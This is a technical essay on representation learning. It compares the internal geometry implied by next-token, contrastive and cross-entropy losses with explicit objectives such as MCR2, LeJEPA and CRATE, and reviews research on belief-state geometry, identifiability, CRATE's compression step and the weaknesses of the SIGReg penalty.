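Explicit representation objectives may not differ as sharply from ordinary training losses as their supporters and many of their critics assume. For several ordinary losses, researchers have worked out what a network's internal vectors look like when the loss reaches its minimum, and the results resemble the targets of MCR2 and LeJEPA. On this view, next-token and contrastive training also specify a representation, although it does not appear in the loss formula.

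### Predicting text and compressing it

If a token has a loss of 3 bits, a computer can store it in 3 bits using a code that gives shorter descriptions to more probable tokens. Decoding the file requires the same model. With arithmetic coding, a whole text takes at most about two bits more than the sum of its losses, so a lower next-token loss means a smaller file.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe a simple process that we can use as an example. It repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Six tokens might be 011010. A model that ignores the context gives each token a probability of 1/2 and needs 6 bits. An ideal predictor that knows the cycle, but not where in the cycle the text starts, does better:

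| Token | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 3.58 bits. Multiplying the probabilities gives 1/12, the probability of the whole string, and −log₂(1/12) is also 3.58 bits. So minimizing the loss token by token is the same as minimizing the code length of whole documents. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) states this in terms of KL divergence. If one model's average loss per token is lower than another's by Δ, then its KL divergence from the training distribution is lower by nΔ for documents of n tokens.

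MCR2 also measures bits, but it measures those needed to store a set of vectors to a given precision, whereas the next-token loss measures those needed to store the text. To work out what the next-token loss implies about the vectors, we need to know what a network must represent to predict well.

### The internal geometry that prediction requires

To predict the repeating cycle, a network has to track which stage the cycle has reached. Shai and colleagues use the term "belief state" for the probabilities of the stages, given the tokens so far. At the start, each stage has a probability of 1/3. After a 1, the random bit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. After 01, the random bit is certain to come next. Each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle.

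In general, suppose the row of numbers η is the current belief state and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. After token x, the new belief state is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

where **1** is a column of ones, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A belief state contains more than the next-token probabilities. After both 01 and 10, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the token after that is always 0 in the first case and is 0 only a quarter of the time in the second. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps only its current internal state, must preserve this difference to predict as well as possible. It is less obvious that a transformer must do so, because it can look back at earlier tokens.

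Shai and colleagues calculated the belief states of a process with three hidden states and three tokens. Plotted in a triangle, these belief states form a fractal. They then trained a small transformer on the process using only the next-token loss, and a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the three probabilities reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also reproduced it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, every point moved to the centre of the triangle.

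In that process, the next-token probabilities alone would produce the same pattern. Results from a second process ruled out this explanation. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95) but not between next-token probabilities (0.31). However, this geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the vectors from all layers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as the mechanism that builds such belief states from earlier tokens.

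Realistic data would have far more hidden states for a network to represent. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on tokens that each combined the outputs of five independent processes. Each process varied in two dimensions. A network that tracked every combination of the five would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked them separately would need 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance, and each process had its own, approximately orthogonal subspace. This looks much like the optimum of MCR2, with processes in place of classes, although the loss had no coding-rate term. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a linear map also recovered the belief states of two processes that influenced each other, with an R² of at least 0.992.

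All these transformers were small and trained on data from the processes in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ready-made language models with up to 9 billion weights. They gave each model 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden processes, one process at a time and with no explanation. They had designed 30 of the processes for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that point, linear maps recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

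They also changed the internal vectors at the last ten positions to match a different belief state. The models' predictions moved towards those the new belief state implied, so the representation affects what the models do. Injecting an unrelated belief state didn't cause this shift.

These results are impressive because the researchers derived the geometry before measuring it. But they chose processes with little randomness and a distinctive geometry, and the models may represent other features from which belief states can be calculated. The smallest model gave weaker results, and even the largest typically predicted about as accurately as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

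### What token prediction puts into embeddings

Belief states describe contexts, but a language model also has a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Wang (2026) proves in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that, under certain regularity conditions, an accurate predictor must place tokens close together if they appear in similar contexts and far apart if they don't. For example, "sheep" and "goat" appear in similar contexts, such as before "grazed", while "lorry" appears in different ones. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the rank correlation between vector distance and difference in context was 0.79.

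The guarantee is weaker for rare tokens. Its error term is √(ε/p), where ε is the prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer token. If ε is 0.0001, the term is 0.1 for a token that makes up 1% of the text. For a token that makes up 0.01%, the term is 1, the largest possible difference between contexts on Wang's scale, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that token.

### The geometry at the optimum of InfoNCE

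The case is more direct for contrastive training. Networks trained with InfoNCE usually rescale every embedding to length 1, so all the vectors lie on a sphere. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, prove that as the number M of non-matching examples grows, the loss minus log M approaches

$$-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\big[z\cdot z^{+}\big]+\mathbb E_{z}\Big[\log\mathbb E_{z^-}\,e^{\,z\cdot z^-/\tau}\Big]$$

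where z and z⁺ are the embeddings of matching views, z⁻ is the embedding of a random other input and τ is a constant called the temperature.

The first part is lowest when matching views have identical embeddings, which Wang and Isola call alignment. The second is lowest when the embeddings as a whole are spread evenly over the sphere, which they call uniformity. For embeddings on a circle and a temperature of 1, the second part has these values:

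| Arrangement | Spreading term (nats) |
|---|---|
| All at one point | 1 |
| Half at each of two points 90° apart | 0.620 |
| Half at each of two opposite points | 0.434 |
| A quarter at each corner of a square | 0.240 |
| Evenly around the circle | 0.236 |

This is nearly the same geometry as LeJEPA's. If we rescale vectors from an isotropic Gaussian to length 1, they are spread evenly over the sphere. With 768 dimensions, their lengths vary by only about 2.5%, so rescaling divides them all by nearly the same number. As with a Gaussian target, only the agreement between views ties the vectors to content.

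Wang and Isola also trained networks on the two properties directly, making the implicit specification an explicit objective. On ImageNet-100, the best of these networks reached 74.6% accuracy with a linear probe, compared with 72.8% for the best network trained with a contrastive loss. On full ImageNet the two were almost equal, at 67.7% and 67.5%. With sentences from books, the contrastive loss did better. Classifiers trained on its embeddings correctly labeled 77.5% of film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 73.8% for the direct objective. So two objectives with the same ideal optimum can produce representations of different quality in practice. All these scores come from data similar to the data used to fit the classifiers, so they don't measure performance under distribution shift.

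### Recovering hidden variables with ordinary losses

Linear identifiability is the strongest argument for Gaussian embeddings, and contrastive learning had a counterpart five years earlier. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) assume that the hidden variables form a point on a sphere, that all points are equally likely, and that the matching view comes from a bell-shaped distribution around that point. They also assume that different points always produce different images.

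With unlimited non-matching examples, InfoNCE then measures how far the network's distribution of matches is from the true one. At the minimum the two distributions are equal, so the network must preserve angles. If two settings of the hidden variables are 60° apart, their embeddings must be too. Only rotations and reflections preserve every angle, so the network recovers the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale.

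In simulations, a linear fit recovered ten variables with an R² of 99.4% when the assumptions held and at least 98.1% in a range of cases that violated them. Recovery failed when the overall distribution of the variables was narrower than the distribution of matches around each point. Matching pairs then look no more alike than random pairs, so the network has nothing to learn from.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) extended this to ordinary classification in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. They assume that each class is a bell-shaped cluster on a sphere and that there are enough classes, pointing in sufficiently varied directions. A network that exactly minimizes cross-entropy then represents the hidden variables up to a linear map, even though the labels give only the class. Two of the coauthors, Balestriero and Klindt, later developed the theory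 of LeJEPA.

This result differs from neural collapse, in which each class shrinks to almost a single vector, because the clusters here overlap and the correct class probabilities depend on exactly where a point lies. Suppose two cluster centres are 90° apart and the concentration, which measures how tight the clusters are, is 10. A point 40° from the first centre and 50° from the second belongs to the first class with a probability of 77%. At 30° and 60°, the probability is 97.5%. To get both probabilities right, the network has to preserve the points' positions. With a concentration of 50, the probabilities are 99.8% and almost exactly 100%, so the labels contain very little information about position.

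The simulations fit this explanation. With five variables and 100 classes, recovery was nearly perfect at a concentration of 10 (an R² of 99.7%) but fell to 65.5% at 50. It also fell to 82.1% with 20 variables instead of five. In classifiers trained on ImageNet, linear probes detected most of the human-annotated properties, such as differences in shape, better than chance. This supports the theory only loosely, because those properties are probably not the true variables behind the photographs.

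### Guarantees for new data

Ordinary losses also have performance guarantees, though most apply only to new data from the training distribution. A bound in Cao and Vempala implies that if a model's next-token loss is within 0.002 nats of the minimum, no test that examines ten tokens at a time can flag the model's text more than 10 percentage points more often than real text. They also prove that a recurrent network that minimizes the loss for its size can pass all such tests of limited complexity, even if its loss is not close to the minimum possible for any model. The prompts in these tests come from the training distribution.

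*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) bounds the average gap between training loss and test loss. The bound grows with the mutual information between the training data and the learned weights, and shrinks as the amount of text increases. In the paper's experiments on short stories, longer contexts reduced both losses but widened the gap between them. The test data here also come from the same source as the training data.

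*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) gives a bound for one kind of distribution shift, in models that write out intermediate steps. For example, a model might learn to translate English into French and French into German, then have to translate English into German. If every step resembles the training data, the loss on the new task is at most a constant times the sum of the losses on the steps. For ten steps of one token each, with a loss of 0.001 per step and a maximum loss of 4.6 on any token, the bound is about 0.07.

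If the steps themselves change, for example from news to medical text, the bound gains another term. For each step, this term is the largest difference between the old and new losses across all models the developer could have trained. Measuring this difference generally requires correct answers from the new setting, and so does checking the condition that limits a classifier's error under MCR2.

### Equal losses, different networks

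One fair objection is that these optima exist only for idealized data. The recovery theorems require an exact minimum and hidden variables with a particular distribution, and Wang and Isola point out that no encoder can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity on a finite set of images. The objection applies almost equally to explicit objectives, whose theorems also depend on idealized data or on vectors that can move freely.

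A more serious problem for next-token training is that the loss constrains only the outputs. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights. It perfectly predicts the process with two random bits, but its internal vectors don't represent the belief states linearly. The linear geometry in trained networks must therefore come partly from the architecture and the training method.

Even the scale of the representation can vary without affecting the loss. In Wang's theory, a token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the context's representation. If we double the first coordinate of every token embedding and halve the first coordinate of every context representation, the predictions stay the same, but the distances between tokens change.

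The outputs may also depend on only a small part of the internal representation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that, on restricted sets of prompts, the final prediction step used fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of many thousands. Training shapes the other dimensions only through their effect on those few.

Training can even favour a representation that makes predictions worse. In another of their 2026 experiments, Shai and colleagues randomly replaced some of the tokens, so tracking the five processes separately lost useful information. At every noise level they tried, the transformers still compressed their representations to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With more noise, the transformers later used more dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. A prediction based on the loss alone would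 therefore have been wrong about the representation early in training.

Networks with equal losses can also behave differently on new data, because the loss weights each context by how often it occurs in training. The repeating cycle never produces 000, so two models could both predict it perfectly even if, after 000, one gave a 99% probability to another 0 and the other gave 99% to a 1. Their losses would be equal until a faulty source began to produce strings containing 000.

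In real text, the unusual contexts are usually rare rather than impossible. If a model's loss is 5 nats too high in one context in a million, its average loss rises by only 0.000005 nats. If those contexts made up a tenth of the text after a shift, the same error would raise the average by 0.5 nats. Differences of this kind occurred among the BERT copies, which agreed on ordinary sentence pairs but disagreed on rearranged ones.

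### The difference that remains

Contrastive training and LeJEPA differ only slightly in their targets. LeJEPA's SIGReg term measures the spread of the embeddings directly, while InfoNCE produces that spread through comparisons with non-matching examples and reaches it exactly only in the limit. We therefore have little reason to expect one to make generalization much more predictable than the other, unless these practical differences matter.

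Next-token training differs more from the explicit objectives. Its loss rewards a network for distinguishing contexts that lead to different futures, but doesn't determine how or in which layer the network arranges their vectors. The coding rate and SIGReg constrain the arrangement of vectors in a chosen layer, but not what each direction represents. Developers can compute either quantity for any set of embeddings, but to check whether a network represents the predicted belief states, they would need to know the hidden process behind the data, which nobody knows for ordinary text. Shai and colleagues also expect the belief states for natural language to have too many dimensions for a transformer to represent without compression, and they leave open what it would discard.

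Developers can combine the two approaches. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds an explicit term to the token-prediction loss that trains the network to predict its own next internal state, so that each state becomes a sufficient summary of the text so far. This puts the summary, or belief state, in a known place instead of leaving it spread across layers. But the summary is sufficient only for predicting continuations that occur in the training distribution, so even a network that learned it perfectly could discard a distinction that matters only in a new setting.

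## Does a trained network carry out its stated objective?

A theorem about an objective's optimum helps predict a network's behaviour only if training brings the network close to that optimum. Researchers have checked this for CRATE, LeJEPA and methods based on mutual information. In all three, the networks can work well, but not quite in the way their stated objectives describe.

### A compression step that expands

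Each CRATE layer begins with an attention step, which is supposed to lower the coding rate of the tokens within a set of subspaces. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found that the step raises the rate instead.

The error comes from an approximation. Take one direction within one subspace, and let σ measure how far the tokens extend along it. With the step size and scaling factor set to 1, this direction costs ½ ln(1 + σ²) nats, and exact gradient descent changes σ to

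$$\sigma-\frac{\sigma}{1+\sigma^2}$$

CRATE's derivation replaces 1/(1 + σ²) with 1 − σ², which gives σ − σ + σ³. The −σ comes from the first-order term in the Taylor expansion of the coding rate, and it pulls the tokens towards zero. The +σ³ comes from the second-order term and weakens that pull. The finished layer keeps only the second-order term, so σ becomes σ + σ³, which pushes the tokens away from zero.

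| Step | Extent, starting at 0.5 | Rate (nats) | Extent, starting at 2 | Rate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.5 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Exact gradient | 0.1 | 0.005 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| Both Taylor terms | 0.125 | 0.008 | 8 | 2.09 |
| Second-order term only | 0.625 | 0.16 | 10 | 2.31 |

Dropping the first-order term raises the rate regardless of token size. Keeping both terms works when σ is below 1 but fails when σ is larger.

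Hu and colleagues tested the step in a stack of 12 attention-only layers, using 196 random tokens of 384 numbers each and six random subspaces per layer. They measured the rate before and after each layer on that layer's own subspaces. The step raised the rate at every layer, and the rate generally rose with depth. Exact gradient descent lowered the rate, but descent on both Taylor terms raised it. Descent on the second-order term alone also raised it, with or without the softmax that CRATE uses.

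Large tokens probably caused the failure with both terms. If the random numbers had a variance of 1, σ² in each subspace would have ranged from about 36 to 484, far beyond where the approximation is accurate. Real CRATE networks normalize their tokens before each step, but standard normalization also gives each token's numbers a variance of 1 unless a learned scaling factor shrinks them.

*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book from the group behind CRATE, acknowledges that the approximation needs small tokens and gets worse as sequences get longer. It presents the softmax as the remedy. For the coding precision used in practice, the derived step in the book is then

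$$\text{new token}=(1-\kappa)\times\text{token}+\kappa\times\text{average of similar tokens}$$

where κ is the step size. If a token is at 1 and similar tokens average 0.9, a step with κ = ½ moves it to 0.95. But the book then defines the CRATE layer as the token plus the average, which moves it to 1.9. No value of κ produces this layer, and the section on CRATE does not explain the change.

### The objective inside full networks

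A full CRATE layer also has a sparsification stage, which could undo the expansion. Hu and colleagues therefore trained 12-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and computed the whole sparse rate reduction objective after each layer, with its sign reversed so that lower values are better.

In networks with random initial weights, the value fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and rose in the later layers. This is close to the intended behaviour, even though the attention step alone does the opposite. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU in the sparsification stage does some of the compressing.

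As training went on, the objective's value got worse at every layer, except in the last few layers of one variant. The networks therefore satisfied the objective best before they had learned to classify anything. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained layers compress too much and discard useful information, which training then restores. If so, the objective describes what the architecture already tends to do, and learning partly counteracts it.

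This seems to conflict with the layer-by-layer improvements that Yu and colleagues measured in trained networks. But they measured only compression and sparsity, not the overall coding rate, which the objective is supposed to keep high. A network could improve the compression term just by shrinking all its tokens, which would also reduce the overall rate.

They also measured compression at the output of each attention step, so their curve includes the effect of the sparsification stages in between. If attention added 1 bit and sparsification then removed 2, the curve would still fall by 1 bit per layer, even though attention was expanding the representation. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* presents the same two measures as evidence that CRATE optimizes its objective, again without reporting the overall rate.

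### Does following the objective improve accuracy?

If CRATE's accuracy came from its objective, correcting the compression step should improve it, and changes with no basis in the objective should not. Hu and colleagues compared several versions of CRATE on CIFAR-10. Most of them change the output matrix, which combines the attention heads' results and which the derivation ties to the subspaces.

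| Version | Weights (millions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As derived, without the first-order term | 3.94 | 76.87% |
| Output matrix fixed at random values | 3.94 | 80.73% |
| Sign of the attention step reversed | 3.94 | 81.52% |
| Output matrix replaced by the identity | 3.94 | 83.18% |
| Output matrix transposed | 3.94 | 85.49% |
| Output matrix learned separately (in use) | 5.71 | 86.67% |

Reversing the sign makes the attention step reduce the coding rate, and it raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points, and by 11.71 points on CIFAR-100. These gains are some evidence that following the objective more faithfully helps. However, transposing the output matrix raised accuracy by 8.62 points on CIFAR-10, although nothing in the objective calls for it. The most accurate version is less faithful to the objective than the sign-reversed one, but it has 45% more weights, so the difference in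 accuracy can't be attributed to faithfulness alone.

The sign-reversed version is not an exact implementation either. It subtracts the average of similar tokens, so a token at 1 whose similar tokens average 0.9 ends up at 0.1. This lowers the coding rate by removing what similar tokens have in common, whereas the original derivation moves each token towards the average.

Hu and colleagues also added the objective to the training loss as a penalty on the last layer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.74 points for the version as derived and by 0.12 for the version in use. When they penalized a randomly chosen layer at each step instead, all four versions they tested became less accurate. The objective is relevant, since its value correlated with the gap between training and validation loss across 64 models, but most of the accuracy of the version in use seems to come from something other than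 the objective.

### Later versions of the layer

The CRATE group has since designed layers that avoid the faulty approximation. The token statistics transformer, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* also describes, starts from an upper bound on the compression term whose gradient needs no matrix inverse or Taylor expansion. The resulting attention step has a minus sign and shrinks each token most in directions where its group of tokens varies little. With 22.6 million weights, the network reached 77.9% on ImageNet, compared with 79.8% for a standard vision transformer of about the same size. However, the derivation of the bound assumes orthogonal matrices, and the developers do not enforce orthogonality in practice.

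The book also describes a design made only of attention layers, which keeps the plus sign, but the book justifies the sign as noise removal. Suppose a token has a part of length 1 inside its subspace and noise of length 0.2 outside it. In the idealized model behind the book's theorem, a step might enlarge the first part to 1.6 and leave the noise at 0.2, so the ratio of signal to noise rises from 5 to 8. The token's coding rate also rises because the token is longer, but the token is closer to its subspace relative to its length. Noise removal may explain what CRATE's attention does better than the original account. The theorem assumes orthogonal subspaces, groups of equal size and a modified softmax that discards small weights.

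*Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) restores the first-order term. The term's approximate gradient is proportional to the difference between the tokens and the attention output, so gradient descent moves each token towards the average of similar tokens. The training loss, rather than the layers, keeps the whole representation spread out.

Developers could also require progress from layer to layer during training. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) presents a method for training a transformer under constraints that force its layers to reduce the loss progressively. These constraints apply to the loss on the network's output, not to a coding rate, but they show that a developer can make each layer improve on the last without relying on a derivation.

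### Collapsed embeddings that pass as Gaussian

LeJEPA's SIGReg penalty uses random one-dimensional projections to push embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that the penalty can be low even when the embeddings are far from this target.

One test of SIGReg used batches of 256 embeddings with 64 numbers each, but confined each batch to a random subspace of 48 or 32 dimensions. Gradient descent then moved the embeddings within that subspace to lower the SIGReg penalty. The passing threshold was set so that 95% of batches drawn from a true 64-dimensional Gaussian would pass. Every 48-dimensional batch passed, as did 90% of the 32-dimensional ones. The 48-dimensional batches scored better than all the batches from the true Gaussian. A random sample from a Gaussian always has some irregularities, and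 gradient descent can smooth them out.

To see why the penalty misses the collapse, suppose that embeddings with d numbers have equal variance in r dimensions and none in the rest, and that their total variance is d. Along a random direction the variance is 1 on average, as it should be. It differs from one direction to another, and the variance of these differences is

$$V=\frac{2(d-r)}{r(d+2)}$$

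With d = 64 and r = 48, V is 32/3168, or 0.010, so the variance along a typical direction is within about 0.1 of the correct value.

A finite batch does not have a variance of exactly 1, even when drawn from a perfect Gaussian. With B embeddings, the measured variance has a variance of about 2/B, which is 0.008 for a batch of 256. The effect of losing 16 dimensions is barely larger than this sampling noise. In a batch of 1,024, the noise falls to 0.002, so the effect is five times as large as the noise. Das and Chaudhari found that SIGReg did reject the 48-dimensional batches at that size.

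More projections do not help in the same way. The expected penalty is approximately

$$c_0+c_1(B-2)V$$

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. The number of projections does not appear in it. Checking more directions gives a more precise average over directions, but each projection still uses the same 256 embeddings. For a fixed proportion of lost dimensions, V also shrinks as embeddings get longer. With 256 numbers per embedding, SIGReg accepted a batch in which three quarters of the dimensions had collapsed.

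Duplicates are also hard to detect, because the expected penalty rises by only 0.8% when one of the 256 embeddings is an exact copy of another.

Das and Chaudhari designed these batches to have a low penalty, so they also checked trained networks. They calculated the effective number of dimensions, which is the square of the variances' sum divided by the sum of their squares. For two coordinates with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, it is 4/3.28, or 1.2. In a LeJEPA network with 64-dimensional embeddings, trained on small photographs in 200 classes, it was 22.6 after 40 passes through the data and 40.0 after 200. They measured this on 10,000 images, and the same number of samples from a true Gaussian would give a value close to 64, so the network had moved towards the target but was still far from it.

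### Why alignment works against the Gaussian target

A better penalty might not solve the problem, because the other half of the LeJEPA loss, alignment, favours a different distribution. Alignment pulls views of the same photograph together. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of a vector is independent of its direction, but Das and Chaudhari show that alignment makes the two dependent.

If all views of photograph i have the same length ρᵢ, and Dᵢ measures how much their directions disagree, then the alignment loss is proportional to

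$$\sum_i \rho_i^2 D_i$$

Suppose the disagreement between views is 0.1 for a clearly visible sheep and 0.4 for a half-hidden one, and the available vector lengths are 7 and 9. If the clear photograph gets the longer vector, the sum of squared length times disagreement is 81 × 0.1 + 49 × 0.4 = 27.7. The opposite assignment gives 37.3. Swapping the lengths doesn't change their overall distribution, so giving ambiguous photographs shorter vectors can always improve alignment. The vectors for these photographs tend to point in particular directions, between the centres of two classes, so length comes to depend on direction.

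The trained networks showed this pattern, with embeddings in a class getting shorter as their directions moved away from the class average. The embeddings of one photograph's views didn't have exactly equal lengths, but for the LeJEPA networks the formula's value was within 3% of the actual alignment loss.

The conflict does not contradict the identifiability theorem for Gaussian embeddings, because ordinary photographs violate an assumption of the theorem's main model. The model assumes that the hidden variables behind every image change by the same kind of random amount between views, so no direction is more ambiguous than another. In a photograph, however, a crop can remove most of a small or half-hidden sheep but little of a large one.

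Das and Chaudhari tested the Gaussian target by splitting it into parts. A vector follows an isotropic Gaussian exactly when its length has the right distribution, its direction is equally likely to be any direction, and the two are independent. Their method, PolarReg, controls the lengths and directions separately. It compares the sorted lengths, and the sorted inner products between the directions of different images, with the values a Gaussian would produce. An optional third penalty enforces independence. They trained networks on ImageNet-100 with three seeds for each version:

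| Penalty | Linear-probe accuracy | Measured dependence of length on direction |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| Lengths, directions and independence | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Lengths and directions only | 81.00% | 114.7 |

Enforcing the full Gaussian target more effectively gained about one point. Dropping the independence requirement gained about one more, and left the embeddings further from a Gaussian's independence than SIGReg's were. The researchers chose the independence penalty's weight to make its gradient as large as another term's, so a smaller weight might have done less harm. A refined version of the method without the independence penalty reached 82.42%.

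In *SPHERE-JEPA*, Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026) change the target in a different way, rescaling every embedding to length 1 and spreading the embeddings evenly over the sphere. They use the same kind of worst-case argument as Balestriero and LeCun but also consider distributions on curved surfaces. With these included, the uniform distribution on the sphere is the best choice for the three types of probe they study. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.8 points, and results on other standard benchmarks were broadly comparable.

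For embeddings with more than 256 dimensions, Nicollier and colleagues still compare each projection with a bell curve, so the main difference from SIGReg is the fixed length. PolarReg improves accuracy by letting length carry information about the image, while SPHERE-JEPA improves it by giving every embedding the same length. These changes depart from the Gaussian in opposite ways, so the exact Gaussian shape is probably not why LeJEPA works. Both methods still keep the embeddings well spread out and pull matching views together.

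### What this means for recovering hidden variables

The identifiability theorem requires only whitened embeddings (uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1), and embeddings can be nearly whitened even if their length and direction are not independent. Das and Chaudhari prove that if length and direction each have the right distribution, the mean squared component of a d-dimensional embedding along every direction is within 2/√d of 1, however length and direction depend on each other. For 256-dimensional embeddings, their exact bound is 0.88 to 1.12.

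SIGReg's weakness is more serious. If 64 variances add up to 64 and the effective number of dimensions is 40, the variances typically differ from 1 by about 0.77. Such embeddings are not close to whitened, so the theorem does not guarantee that they are a rotated or mirrored copy of the hidden variables.

Part of the guarantee could still hold. In the theorem's Gaussian setting, the best-aligned features are linear functions of the hidden variables even if the features have unequal variances. The embedding would then be a stretched copy of the hidden variables, and a linear probe could undo the stretching. But distances between embeddings would no longer match distances between the hidden variables, and the result about planning in the embedding depends on that match. If some directions had no variance, information about some variables would be missing and no probe could recover it. An effective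 dimension of 40 is compatible with 64 directions of unequal variance, or with 40 of equal variance and 24 with none.

The embeddings that the theorem describes also differ from the vectors that developers use. When Das and Chaudhari trained networks on ImageNet, they applied the penalty to the output of a projector, a small network placed after the main one, but their linear probes used vectors from inside the main network. Those vectors may not be Gaussian even if the projector's output is perfectly Gaussian, because the projector can reshape them.

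### Mutual information in a deterministic network

Mutual information poses a more basic problem because, for an ordinary network, it may not depend on the weights at all. Under the information bottleneck objective, a representation T should keep the information that predicts the label and discard as much other information about the input X as possible, so training should reduce I(X;T), the mutual information between X and T.

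Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same photograph always gives the same vector. Suppose X is one of 50,000 equally likely photographs and no two have the same vector T. The vector then identifies the photograph, so the mutual information I(X;T) is log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. Moving two vectors closer together doesn't change this figure unless they become identical. If the inputs and vectors both vary continuously, a vector can carry unlimited digits of information about its input, and I(X;T) is typically infinite. In either case, almost any small change to the weights leaves I(X;T) unchanged.

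Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) that training has two phases. In their small networks, information about the input in the hidden layers first rose as the network learned the labels, then slowly fell. They linked this compression to the randomness of training on small batches and argued that compression helps networks generalize.

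To get a finite, changing value, they divided the range of each unit's output into 30 bins and treated all outputs in a bin as equal. Suppose four inputs give outputs of −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. These outputs fall into four bins, so the measured information is 2 bits. If training moves the outputs to −0.99, −0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, they fall into two bins and the measured information drops to 1 bit. But the four outputs still differ, so the true information remains 2 bits.

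*On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) traced the compression phase largely to the activation function. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1, so growing weights push many outputs into the end bins. Networks with ReLU units, whose outputs have no upper limit, generally showed no compression phase and could still generalize well. The phase also appeared in tanh networks trained on the full dataset at every step, so it did not depend on the randomness of small batches.

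Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made I(X;T) meaningful by adding a little random noise to each unit's output. The noise makes nearby vectors hard to tell apart, so I(X;T) is finite and depends on the weights. Some of their networks did show compression, which happened when inputs from the same class gathered into tight clusters. They concluded that the earlier measurements with bins had tracked this clustering, not a loss of information.

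So the change in the representation was real, but it was geometric. The coding rate avoids the problem because its formula includes a finite precision ε, which makes it sensitive to how far apart the vectors are. That is an advantage of stating an objective geometrically, although the choice of ε affects the result, just as the bin width did.

### More information, worse representations

A related group of methods is designed to maximize the mutual information between the embeddings of two views. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019), Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues tested whether maximizing mutual information explains the methods' success. In some of their experiments, the two views were the top and bottom halves of handwritten digits.

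One set of experiments used reversible encoders, which lose no information whatever their weights. The true mutual information between the embeddings was therefore constant, yet training on an estimate of it made images of digits easier to classify with a linear probe. Reversible encoders could also be trained to make the digits harder to classify than they were from the raw pixels. Mutual information was the same in both cases, so it could not explain the difference in how easily the digits were classified.

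The researchers then varied the critic, the part of the training setup that scores whether two embeddings match. A more flexible critic can give a tighter bound on mutual information, but simpler critics often led to better representations. A flexible critic can identify matches even when the embeddings are tangled, whereas training with a critic close to an inner product pushes the encoder to arrange them simply. Much of the benefit came from the form of the critic, which is only an estimation detail under the stated objective.

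### Bad estimates, unfinished training and wrong targets

These cases involve three failures with different consequences for prediction.

A bad estimate of the target lets a network score well without having the property the designers wanted. Two examples are SIGReg's acceptance of collapsed batches and the sign error in CRATE's gradient. Developers can test for this failure by improving the estimate without changing the target. Doing so improved LeJEPA's score by about one point, but Ryu and colleagues' more accurate version of InfoNCE did not improve performance on downstream tasks.

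Optimization is incomplete when the network has not reached the target, even if the estimate is good. The effective dimension of the LeJEPA embeddings rose a lot between pass 40 and the end of training, so longer training or a larger penalty might have raised it further. CRATE is a harder case because its usual training loss, cross-entropy, does not reward the network for meeting the coding-rate objective. In both cases, a theorem about the exact optimum is of little use without a bound on what happens when the network falls short of it.

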